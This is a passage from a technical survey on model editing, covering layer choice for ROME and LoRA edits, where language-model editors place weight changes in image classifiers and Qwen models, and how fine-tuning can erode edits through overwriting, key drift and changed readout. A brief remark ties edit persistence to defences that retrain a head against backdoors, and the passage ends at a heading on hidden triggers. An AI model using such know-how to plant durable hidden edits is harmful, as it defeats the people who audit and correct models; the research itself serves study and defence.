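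WikiBio, a test set of biographical texts, was harder. In GPT-2 XL, edit success was 89.0% with the best layer for each fact, 82.6% with the best single layer for all facts, and 68.9% with the layer chosen by causal tracing. Datta and colleagues also report that causal tracing does better than choosing a layer at random, so it has some value as a rough guide. Testing layers directly on a small sample of facts gives better results.

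Learned editors seem less sensitive to the choice of layer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Direct success was 94.8% in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. The differences were larger on a finer-grained test of generalisation, where the scores were 70.9%, 75.0% and 76.3% in the same order.

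### Rephrased questions and damage to other facts

The choice of layer affects ROME's success on rephrased questions more than on the original ones. When Datta and colleagues edited Llama 2 at randomly chosen layers, success on the original zsRE question averaged 95.8%, compared with 96.3% at the layer their own method selected. On rephrased questions, success was 81.2% at the random layers and 89.9% at the selected layer.

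He and colleagues traced this effect to the keys that ROME uses. For 500 facts in GPT-J, they compared the key for the subject's name in the original question with the key for the same name in a rephrased question. The average cosine similarity between the two keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. A ROME edit in a later layer therefore has less effect on a rephrased question.

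*LSTMem* (2026) reports a different kind of test on Qwen3.5 2B, which has 24 layers. The researchers trained LoRA additions in only the first, middle or last eight layers, with 835,584 trainable parameters each time, and inserted 19,086 zsRE facts. The table shows their results beside those of He and colleagues for 100 CounterFact facts. The scoring differs, so the percentages are comparable only within each method.

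| Method and model | Edited layers | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Other facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 5 | 100% | 99.5% | 76.3% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10 | 100% | 98.5% | 69.3% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 15 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 65.6% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 20 | 94.0% | 73.0% | 65.6% |
| LoRA, Qwen3.5 2B | 1 to 8 | 56.9% | 51.6% | 94.4% |
| LoRA, Qwen3.5 2B | 9 to 16 | 63.2% | 60.1% | 92.7% |
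| LoRA, Qwen3.5 2B | 17 to 24 | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

ROME edits carry over less well to rephrased questions when they are made in later layers, whereas LoRA edits carry over better. This is probably because ROME ties its change to the subject's name, while LoRA can also change how the model processes the rest of the question. Better generalisation is therefore a good reason to edit early layers with ROME, but the advantage depends on the editing method.

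In both experiments, edits to later layers disturbed more of the other facts. In the LoRA experiment, preservation fell by about 18 percentage points from the middle layers to the last ones, even though the training objective explicitly protected the unrelated facts used in the test. But low damage alone is a poor reason to choose a layer, because an edit that has no effect also does no damage. Park and Jo left damage out of their selection criteria because the layers with the least damage tended to produce edits that were too weak.

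### Questions that combine two facts

Early edits have a clear weakness when a question requires two facts in sequence. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", a model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall that it is in the United Arab Emirates. An editor could change the first step, by making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, or the second, by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. He and colleagues made both kinds of edit with ROME at four layers of GPT-J and measured how often the model answered the combined question correctly:

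| Edited layer | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

Later edits work better for the second fact, but a 10% success rate is still low, partly because edits at layer 20 often fail even on a rephrased question about the edited fact alone. The model answered such questions correctly in only 28.1% of cases after edits at layer 20, against 79.7% at layer 5. Dividing the success rates for the second fact by these figures gives 36% for layer 20 and 5% for layer 5, so the later layer's advantage is much larger among edits that generalise at all.

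*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the order matters. The combined question never names the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to infer which building is meant. In GPT-J, the signal for an unnamed subject like this peaks at the last token of the question in layers 15 to 17, and the signal for the final answer peaks in layers 21 to 24. When Zhang and colleagues removed the subject's signal from the outputs of individual MLP blocks, the answer's signal weakened most in layers 17 to 21. An edit at layer 5 acts before the model has identified the building, so the key that should trigger the edit never appears at that layer.

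They confirmed the weakness with PMET, a relative of MEMIT that edits early layers. After PMET edits, GPT-J answered 64.3% of combined questions correctly when the edited fact came first, but only 2.9% when it came second. *CaKE* (2025) reports that ROME fails in the same way, while WISE, which edits late layers, does worse when the edited fact comes first.

Moving the edit deeper solves only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues added a second round of edits in deeper layers, using prompts that require two steps, and accuracy on combined questions rose from 15.9% to 28.4%. Accuracy was only 17.7% when the second round used one-step prompts in the deeper layers, and 15.1% when it used two-step prompts in the early layers. Editing only the deeper layers gave 23.1%, but efficacy on direct questions fell to 66.6%, from 88.2% with PMET. The same fact may therefore need one edit where the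 model reads the subject's name and another where it uses a subject it has worked out.

He and colleagues instead used ROME to insert copies of each fact at six layers between 5 and 20. Average accuracy on combined questions rose to 31.6%, compared with 16.1% for layer 5 alone, but neighbourhood success on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%. The copies strengthened the new answer so much that the model often gave it where it did not belong. When the edited fact was the first step in a combined question, the model often gave the answer to that step instead of the final answer, for example naming the Eiffel Tower when the question asked for a country. With six copies, this error replaced 55.8% of otherwise correct answers, compared with 29.8% for a single edit at layer 5 and 3.2% for the unedited model.

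## Where language models place edits when they may choose

In weight-space programming, the editing model picks which layer to change, and its choice is visible in the finished edit, whereas in a layer-by-layer experiment the researcher picks the layer and then observes how well the edit works.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the blog post that introduced the practice, Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks and asked it to identify what a network does, repair a faulty one or write a new one from scratch. Two of their eight experiments repaired trained networks. One network controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp, which it never managed to do. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, after which the car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The other network was a small language model that kept repeating itself.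 Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the car result rests on one task and one edit, and the language model result on one run per budget. These cases show where an edit can work, but researchers need many edits made under the same rules to learn where editors usually make their changes.

### Six hundred edits to image classifiers

Ropinski and Kranz collected such a set for *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) to classify images, then asked language models for three kinds of change:

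- moving a concept to another class, for example one bird species from landbirds to waterbirds
- correcting a frequent confusion between two classes
- correcting errors on one kind of picture, such as sketches

For each request, the editor received five or eight support images, each labelled with the class the network should assign it, and 64 reference images whose predictions should stay the same. It saw how the network responded to the images, but not the images themselves. It could probe the network 20 times, read weights 30 times and make 8 edits of up to 65,536 weights each, anywhere in the network. It could not use gradients, training or extra layers.

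The main comparison covers 600 edits by two models. "Backbone" here means every layer before the head.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 292 | 308 |
| Changed the head's weights | 291 | 296 |
| Changed the head's weights and its bias | 151 | 199 |
| Changed the backbone | 4 | 14 |

The rare backbone edits were also mostly late in the network, with 17 of the 18 changing a bias just before the last nonlinear step of a ResNet-18. Three weaker open-weight language models also avoided the backbone, changing it in only 7 of 747 recorded edits, although Gemma, one of the three models, often changed nothing.

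Rehearsing head edits during training cannot be the main reason Opus preferred to edit the head, because it changed the head in 69 of its 73 edits to networks with standard training. Two of Ropinski and Kranz's four training methods rehearsed head edits. One of these, their own Edit-Ready Training, simulates head edits during training and adjusts the features so that such edits work well. Ropinski and Kranz chose to rehearse head edits because Opus had mostly made them in a preliminary study.

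Both models edited the same layer, but their edits differed. A typical Opus edit was almost exactly rank-one, with over 99% of its squared size in a single component. It changed only the rows for the old and the new class, and only 2% to 8% of the features in those rows. Astra spread its changes much more widely. In ResNet-18 it changed the weights of 206 of the 512 features on average, compared with 20 for Opus, and in 62 of its 292 edits it rewrote the whole head. But the average size of the change in ResNet-18 was similar, at 1.53 for Astra and 2.15 for Opus, so counting changed weights exaggerates the difference.

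### Why edits gather in the head

An edit's effect is easiest to predict in the head, because no later layer can alter the result. The head computes the class scores as Wf + b, where f is the vector of features and each row of W belongs to one class. Suppose an editor adds βd to the row of the new class and subtracts it from the row of the old class, where d is a direction in feature space and β a step size. For an image with features f, the new class's score rises by β(d·f) and the old class's score falls by the same amount.

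A small example classifier has three features and two classes. Its weight rows are (1, 0, 1) for landbirds and (0, 1, 0) for waterbirds, and its biases are zero. The editor must move one species from landbirds to waterbirds. The species has average features (3, 1, 3) and the reference images average (3, 1, 0), so they differ only in the third feature and d = (0, 0, 1).

Before the edit, the species scores 6 as a landbird and 1 as a waterbird, a margin of 5. To put waterbird ahead by 1, the edit has to shift the margin by 6. Each unit of β shifts it by 2 × 3 = 6, so β = 1. The landbird row becomes (1, 0, 0) and the waterbird row becomes (0, 1, 1).

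| Image | Features | Landbird and waterbird scores before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen species | (3, 1, 3) | 6 and 1 | 3 and 4 |
| A typical reference image | (3, 1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| A similar landbird | (1, 0.5, 1) | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 |

The edit changes how the network classifies the chosen species but not how it classifies the typical reference image. It also makes the network misclassify a landbird that shares the third feature. The editor could have predicted all three results from the features, without running the network again.

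A change in the backbone is harder to target. If the editor silenced the third feature there, the species would score 3 and 1 and still be classified as a landbird. In a classifier with 20 classes, the same change would affect every class whose row uses that feature. Changes in earlier layers also pass through nonlinear steps, so the editor needs probes to find out their effects.

The experiment's tools also made the head easier to edit. One probe returned how much each feature contributed to the margin between two classes, which is the quantity needed to edit the head. A single edit call could rewrite the entire head of any of the networks. One of the largest convolutional layers in ResNet-18 has 512 × 512 × 3 × 3 weights, about 2.4 million, of which all eight calls together could change only 524,288.

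The edits were easy to predict, but they still did some damage. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by its success rate minus its side effects on new images. On networks with standard training, the average score was 0.63 for Astra and 0.60 for Opus. Across all training methods, the edits also lowered the networks' accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points. The editors could not detect some of the damage because they could check only 64 reference images.

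Opus changed the backbone mainly when there was no clean solution in the head. On the bird task with ResNet-18, which was among the hardest for networks with standard training, it changed the backbone in 5 of 8 edits. After Edit-Ready Training it did so in only 1 of 16, and its typical change to the head was about a fifth as large. This suggests that editors prefer the head as long as the features already separate the concept from everything else. It is unclear whether backbone edits would work better in the hard cases. When Ropinski and Kranz also rehearsed a backbone edit during training, Opus's score fell from 0.73 to 0.61, but the comparison covered only eight species, too few to rule out chance.

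### A repair inside a language model

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 24 layers. Astra changed 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total, in the MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 (counting from 0), about two thirds and five sixths of the way through the network. It did not change the output layer.

The model's main weakness was that it often repeated the same few lines of reasoning until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. After Astra's edit, only 33% did, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit reduced the repetition without adding mathematical skill. When Takehi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself this way, accuracy rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

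Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It averaged the residual stream over each kind of text and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the loop direction u. Each column wⱼ of an MLP block's output matrix pushes the model towards looping by the amount u·wⱼ. The edit replaces

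wⱼ with wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u.

With α = 1, the column no longer has any component along u. Astra chose α = 6, so a column that used to add 1 unit of u now subtracts 5. It applied this edit to the 64 columns in each layer that added the most of u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights. It raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 55%, while a change along a random direction reached only 12.5%.

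The edit acts mostly when the model loops, because the size of the push depends on how active the columns are. In the four loops recorded in TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, the push was two to four times as large inside the loop as elsewhere in the same run.

Astra spent about eight hours choosing the columns and α by trial and error. Barry replaced this search with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. The edit adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, where h is the vector of activations entering the output matrix and v holds one number per column. The program finds the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that gives a strong push away from u on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. The resulting edit needed only eight columns per layer. In Barry's tests, the model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with this edit and 50.9% with Astra's.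 The score was 47.8% when a simple repetition detector computed the loop direction from the model's own answers, with no language model involved.

Barry also reports that adding a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs has the same effect, without changing the weights. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate analysis by Wang and colleagues that also describes the edit as a form of steering. If the repair amounts to adding a suitable vector, the choice of columns matters little, and editing other layers that write to the same residual stream might also work. The linear program does not test this, because Barry kept Astra's two layers.

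### The same fault, repaired elsewhere

A replication with a different editor gives better evidence about the layers. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and task. Opus also found the loops, but it repaired them at the output. In all three runs it scaled down the final normalisation step, which makes the model's word choice more random and so breaks exact repetition. It also made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and made the word "Wait", which opened most of the repeated passages, less likely.

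| Repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Where | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, 50 passes | MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Barry's linear program | MLP blocks of layers 15 and 19 | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Opus, 10 passes | Final normalisation and layers 20 to 23 | 18.5 million | 51.4% |
| Opus, 25 passes | Final normalisation and 7 token vectors | 8,192 | 55.2% |
| Opus, 50 passes | Final normalisation and 5 token vectors | 6,144 | 58.1% |

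A pass is one batched run of the model on practice problems or test texts. Scaling the normalisation alone raised accuracy to only 21% or 22%, so most of the gain came from the changes to specific words.

The fault evidently did not determine where the repair had to go. Opus's runs differed because a bug in Kundu's software prevented Opus from saving changes to the token vectors in the 10-pass run. Opus produced a similar effect by altering eight large matrices in layers 20 to 23 instead. Calling an edit "late" can also be ambiguous, because Qwen3.5-0.8B uses the same table of token vectors to read words in and to score them at the output. An edit to this table therefore changes both the first and the last step of the network.

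The reason the two editors chose differently is less clear. Opus considered removing an internal direction in its 25-pass run but rejected this because the difference between looping and finished answers also reflected how hard the problems were. However, Kundu's tools supplied average activations from every layer, which Astra may not have had. Each study also included only one run per budget.

Hennara and colleagues used software that blocked any change to the token vectors, the output layer or the final normalisation, so Opus could not edit the output directly. They had Opus improve the same Qwen model, which can also process images, on six tasks such as reading handwriting and extracting tables. In the larger-budget run for each task, Opus put its final edit in layer 23, the last one, for five tasks and in layer 14 for the sixth. No edit survived in the part of the network that processes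 images or in the connector that links it to the language model. The one edit Opus tried in the connector worsened results at every level of difficulty.

Predictability again explains the choice, because Opus could calculate exactly how an edit to the last layer would change the next token. But each token a language model generates becomes part of its input, so one changed token affects everything after it. One edit for Arabic handwriting seemed to help when Opus tested it on the correct text, one token at a time, but it worsened the score when the model generated text freely. Edits near the output did help with format problems. The edit for English documents cut the character error rate from 0.67 to 0.36, largely by changing the first token, which determined the format of the rest. No edit enabled the model to read a script it could not already read.

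### Edits that write a task into MLP blocks

Language models edit other parts of the network when the goal is to install a task. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four language models 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and asked them to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, so that it would perform the task without examples in the prompt.

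When a prompt contains examples, they shift the residual stream at its last token in a fairly constant direction, called a task vector. In most runs the editors measured this vector and wrote it into the weights. The sparsest version uses a single key-value pair in an MLP block. The editor sets the key to a vector k that detects the prompt's format and the value to a scaled copy of the task vector v. For an input x, the pair adds all of v when k·x is 1 and roughly (k·x)² times v when k·x is smaller. A weak match of 0.1 adds only about 1% of v, which limits the effect on ordinary text.

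Of 87 completed edits, 32 wrote such pairs and 17 changed only the values in one MLP output matrix. The other 38 changed token vectors or other matrices. The layers also varied. One edit for past tenses combined a token vector, two units in layer 0 and one unit in a late layer. An edit for translation in a 7-billion-parameter model used five units in layer 3. In tests on a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, every edit changed an MLP matrix or the token vectors, and none changed attention.

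Skianis and Likas also tested whether the recognisable part of an edit produced its accuracy. They applied that part alone in 47 cases, and it kept at least 90% of the accuracy in 37. In 5 others, the edit contained a clear key-value pair, but the accuracy came from other changes. Knowing where the weights changed is therefore not always enough to locate the changes that matter.

### How far the pattern extends

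The editors' instructions limited these choices. The image editors were told to make targeted changes, and Skianis and Likas told their editors that damage to general language ability would be measured. Such conditions favour small edits whose effects are easy to contain. But without a cap on the number of changed weights, some edits were very large. For one task in the 7-billion-parameter model, the editor changed 7.06 billion weights.

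The editors also draw on the research literature. In 95 of 138 runs, they used the terms "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted. An editor that picks an MLP block may therefore be following earlier papers, as people do when they copy layer numbers from them, so its choice is not independent evidence that the block is the best place to edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) adds that an editor may find a successful change by search, without understanding the network.

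It is also uncertain whether the pattern holds for larger models or harder requests. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested networks of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that leading models "cannot yet patch language models". *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) found that Astra passed 38 of 58 editing tests on small networks. It passed all 15 in which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 23 of the 43 that depended on unseen data. These 58 tests restricted which weights could change or the rank of the change, so they give little evidence of where Astra would have edited without those limits.

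None of these studies reports training an edited network further, so they provide no evidence on whether an edit in the head lasts longer than one in layer 15. The question matters because some defences against backdoors retrain the head.

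## Which layers fine-tuning changes, and how that can break an edit

Fine-tuning can change both a layer's weights and its representations, the vectors it outputs for a given input. One can change without the other. If only layer 1 gets new weights, the representations at every later layer still change. Changes in representations can therefore build up with depth even when the weights change evenly across layers. Either kind of change can break an edit, because the edit depends on its own matrix staying intact and on the surrounding layers continuing to supply and use the same vectors.

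### Early findings on BERT

The first measurements came from BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers in its base version. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared the similarities among 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning. Most of the change was in the top layers, but how far down it extended depended on the task. A model trained to answer questions behaved much like the original up to layer 7, while one trained to parse grammar began to differ at layer 4 or 5. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) confirmed that higher layers change more, and found that groups of examples with the same label largely kept their positions relative to one another.

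### The depth profile in 240 runs

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested whether this pattern extends beyond BERT. The 240 training runs cover 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including transformers, a recurrent network and Mamba. Some runs kept the model's original training objective, and others used a different one, such as SimCSE, which trains a model to produce useful sentence vectors.

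For each run, Billa recorded the representations of 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. The main measure of change is the Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after centring the two sets of vectors, scaling them to the same overall size, and rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. It is 0 if the sets are identical up to rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means change increases towards the output.

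The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 main runs with ordinary optimisers. The exception, a code model called CodeGen trained with frozen normalisation layers, had a slope of −0.03. Billa added 12 combinations of model and objective at larger scales, and all of them also had positive slopes. The standard setting gave later layers slightly higher learning rates, but the pattern also held when every layer had the same rate.

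A positive slope does not guarantee a steady rise, as these four runs show:

| Run | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original task | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 medium, original task | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-160M, original task | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
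| Pythia-160M, SimCSE | 0.13 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The columns give relative depth, from input to output. In the last run, the representations changed most at 40% depth and only half as much at the output, yet the fitted line slopes steeply upwards. Billa describes all 189 profiles as rising steadily or nearly so, but that description does not match this profile.

How much of the change is concentrated at the end of the network depends on the model and the measure. By a second measure, CKA, the last layer accounts for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 and 41% in BERT-base. In one run of the OPT model, it accounts for nearly all of the change by CKA but only 56% by Procrustes distance. The change also tends to increase more steeply toward the last layer when the new objective differs more from the original one, a pattern Billa found in eight of nine models.

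In one of the BERT settings, Billa froze the weights in the lower half of the layers, but the representations at 40% depth still moved by 0.09, compared with 0.11 in the standard run. This is probably because the token vectors that feed these layers could still change.

### The profile when every layer takes equal steps

Later layers are closer to the error that drives training and tend to receive larger updates, so the depth profile might only reflect the size of the updates. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step to 0.1% of the size of the layer's weights, without changing the update's direction.

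In models whose MLP block takes the output of attention as part of its input (BERT, OPT and GPT-2), the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases. In models whose attention and MLP blocks work side by side on the same vector (Pythia and CodeGen), it stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8, with a third case just above zero. But the difference did not hold at larger scale. The table shows the slopes for each model's original training task:

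| Model | Block type | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.17 | 0.27 |

With SimCSE, the slope vanished or turned negative in all four small left-to-right models. Billa's explanation is that this objective gives their early layers almost no gradient, so enlarging those layers' updates mostly adds noise.

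Update size therefore explains only part of the depth profile, and only in some models. Billa chose the control's step size to match the overall change in ordinary training, but in the small Pythia model the representations moved about 2 to 11 times as far. The profile also isn't flat, despite its zero slope. The change is 0.37 near the input, 0.96 at 40% depth and 0.48 at the output, so an edit at 40% depth sits where the change is about twice as large as at either end or more.

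### Change in the weights

The size of the weight change also tends to grow towards the output, though less sharply. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments…*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models. The weights changed most in the upper layers, but the amount of change at about 60% depth best predicted how much a model improved.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured changes in both weights and representations. In OLMo2 13B, a 40-layer model, the weight change roughly doubled, from 0.05 in the early layers to just over 0.10 in the last. The change in the average representation was far more uneven, at less than 1 unit in most layers and more than 12 in the last few. Part of this unevenness may come from longer vectors in late layers, since the representation measure does not correct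 for length. The weight figures cover only the attention matrices, whereas most factual edits change MLP matrices.

Low-rank training can distribute changes across layers differently from full fine-tuning. In *NormTune*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long reasoning examples. LoRA and two similar methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in earlier layers. The gap in the early layers was not significant on short commonsense questions or on a long-document task. With both full and low-rank training, the most-changed layer changed about six times as much as the least-changed one.

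In *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), a method for selecting which LoRA parameters to train chose mostly parameters in the lower layers of three Qwen models, but the models' predictions changed most in the later layers. The paper reports that the effects of these updates compounded through the network, whereas earlier work found that later computation often corrected the effects of rank-one edits to early layers.

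### Change and causal importance

The layers that change most in fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, using two datasets for each task. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer. This method uses gradients to approximate the effect of replacing a connection's signal with the signal from a corrupted input, such as a film review with its emotive words masked.

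Li, Sen and colleagues found that the 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to keep at least 90% of a model's performance. When they replaced the signals on these connections, performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for the same number of random connections. The important components were concentrated in a few layers, but the representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network. They conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance.

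Some mismatch is expected, because the representation at a late layer includes the effects of every earlier change, while an attribution score applies to particular connections. The finding still matters for edits, because a depth profile shows where fine-tuning moves the network's vectors, and an edit can survive large movements that don't affect its answer.

### One gradient step on an edited matrix

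We can calculate how fine-tuning affects an edit in a simplified case, a single linear matrix trained by plain gradient descent. The derivation is below, but its predictions for real networks need testing.

Suppose an edited matrix W′ maps the key k to the value v. For each training input, let x be the vector that enters the matrix and δ the error vector, which is the gradient of the error with respect to the matrix's output. One step with learning rate η gives

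W″ = W′ − η(δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + …).

Multiplying by k shows what happens to the edit:

W″k = v − η[(x₁·k)δ₁ + (x₂·k)δ₂ + …].

Each training input x changes the response to the key k in proportion to their dot product, x·k. An input perpendicular to the key has no effect on the edit, however large the error on that input.

The ROME example from earlier produced W′ = [1 0; 0.4 2.6], which maps the key (1, 1) to (1, 3). Let the learning rate be 0.1 and the error vector (0, 2), and compare a step on each of two training inputs:

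| Training input | Overlap with the key | Matrix after the step | Response to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | [1 0; 0.2 2.6] | (1, 2.8) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | [1 0; 0.2 2.8] | (1, 3) |

The second input changes the matrix more (0.28 versus 0.20) but leaves the edit unchanged. The size of the weight change in an edited layer is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the edit was damaged.

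Fine-tuning can change the same weights as an edit even when the training data is not about the edited fact. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates at least a tenth of an MLP block's key-value pairs. If two inputs each activated a random tenth of 4,096 pairs, they would share about 41. This may help explain why Wen and Zhang saw edits disappear even when the training data shared no subject, relation or object with the edits.

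Training can also work against an edit by repairing its side effects. In the example, the edit shifted the output for the common key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4). If the training data favour the old output, with a squared error, the error vector is (0, 0.4), and correcting it also lowers the response to the edited key. Summed over the example's five ordinary keys, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 moves that response from (1, 3) to (1, 2.68). For any ROME edit, if the training inputs are the ordinary keys and their targets are the old outputs, the first step changes the response by

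−η g ‖k‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k),

where g is the gap that the edit closed and C is the covariance matrix in ROME's formula. This always points back towards the old value.

Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning removes AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's. By the reasoning above, AlphaEdit's edits should instead be hard to overwrite, because they act through directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training can freely change the matrix along these directions because the error does not depend on them. But in plain gradient descent, an input cannot change the matrix along a direction it does not contain, so something this simplified case leaves out must explain the result.

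Fine-tuning may break an AlphaEdit edit for several reasons. The fine-tuning inputs may lie along directions that were rare in the Wikipedia sample used to compute AlphaEdit's projection. Adam, the usual optimiser, also rescales the update to each weight separately, which can create overlap where there was none. For example, (2, −1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1, 1), but Adam's first step makes every weight's change about the same size, so the input's pattern becomes (1, −1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (1, 1, 1). LoRA can also create overlap, because its first step depends on the overlap between Ax and Ak, and perpendicular x and k can overlap after the matrix A compresses them to eight dimensions.

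Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, is a less likely cause. With Billa's learning rate and decay, it would shrink an edit by only about 0.3% over 15,000 steps.

### Three ways an edit can fail

In a real network, the edited matrix sits between other layers that also change. Treat the later layers as a linear map R, so that the edit's effect on the answer is RWk, where W is now the edited matrix. For small changes, the product rule gives

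d(RWk) = R(dW)k + RW(dk) + (dR)Wk.

Each term corresponds to a different kind of failure.

**Overwriting.** The edited matrix changes its response to the key, as in the calculation above.

**Key drift** occurs when fine-tuning changes earlier layers, so that the matrix receives a different key and no longer gives the intended value. In the ROME example, the edit adds (0, 2) to the output for the key (1, 1). If the key drifts to (0.5, 1), the edit still adds 1.8 to the second coordinate, or 90% of the intended amount. If it drifts to (1, 0.5), the edit adds only 1.2, or 60%. Drift in a rarely used direction does more damage because ROME relies more on such directions. AlphaEdit relies on them entirely. In its version of the example, the drift to (1, 0.5) removes half of the edit, while the drift to (0.5, 1) removes nothing. Key drift might therefore explain why AlphaEdit's edits are fragile,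 though nobody appears to have tested this.

**Changed readout.** The matrix still gives the right value, but later layers respond to it differently. Suppose those layers compute the new answer's lead over the old one as −2 times the value's first coordinate plus 1 times its second. The value (1, 3) then gives a lead of 1. If fine-tuning reduces the second factor from 1 to 0.6, the lead becomes −0.2 and the old answer returns.

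### Predictions for early, middle and late edits

The depth profiles suggest how much each failure should matter at different positions:

| Edited layer | Overwriting | Key drift | Changed readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low | Low | High |
| Middle | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Late | High | High | Low |
| Head | High | High | None |

An early edit has few layers before it, and fine-tuning usually changes those layers little. But its value must then pass through almost the whole network, including the layers that change most. An edit to the head has no later layers to disturb it, but it depends on features that carry the accumulated changes of every earlier layer. A middle edit can be disturbed by changes both before and after it. Every position is vulnerable to at least one of the three failures. The table is not enough to rank the positions overall, because the depth profiles do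 not show how much a given amount of drift matters for a particular answer.

The existing measurements may also understate key drift. Procrustes distance ignores rotation, which can break an edit. If fine-tuning rotated every vector by 90 degrees, turning (1, 1) into (1, −1), the Procrustes distance would be zero, but the ROME edit would add −1.2 to the second coordinate instead of 2. Zhao and colleagues also compared the vectors directly, without rotating them, and again found little movement before the last few layers, which supports the low estimate for early edits. However, both studies mostly average over all the tokens in an input, whereas a ROME edit depends on the vector at a single token.

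Freezing different layers during fine-tuning can separate the three failures. Training only the edited layer can cause only overwriting, training only earlier layers can cause only key drift, and training only later layers can cause only changed readout. Existing tests suggest that more than one of these failures occurs. Wen and Zhang found the greatest loss of edits when training included the edited layer, but Cheng and colleagues found substantial loss even when it did not.

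### Triggers that the training data lack

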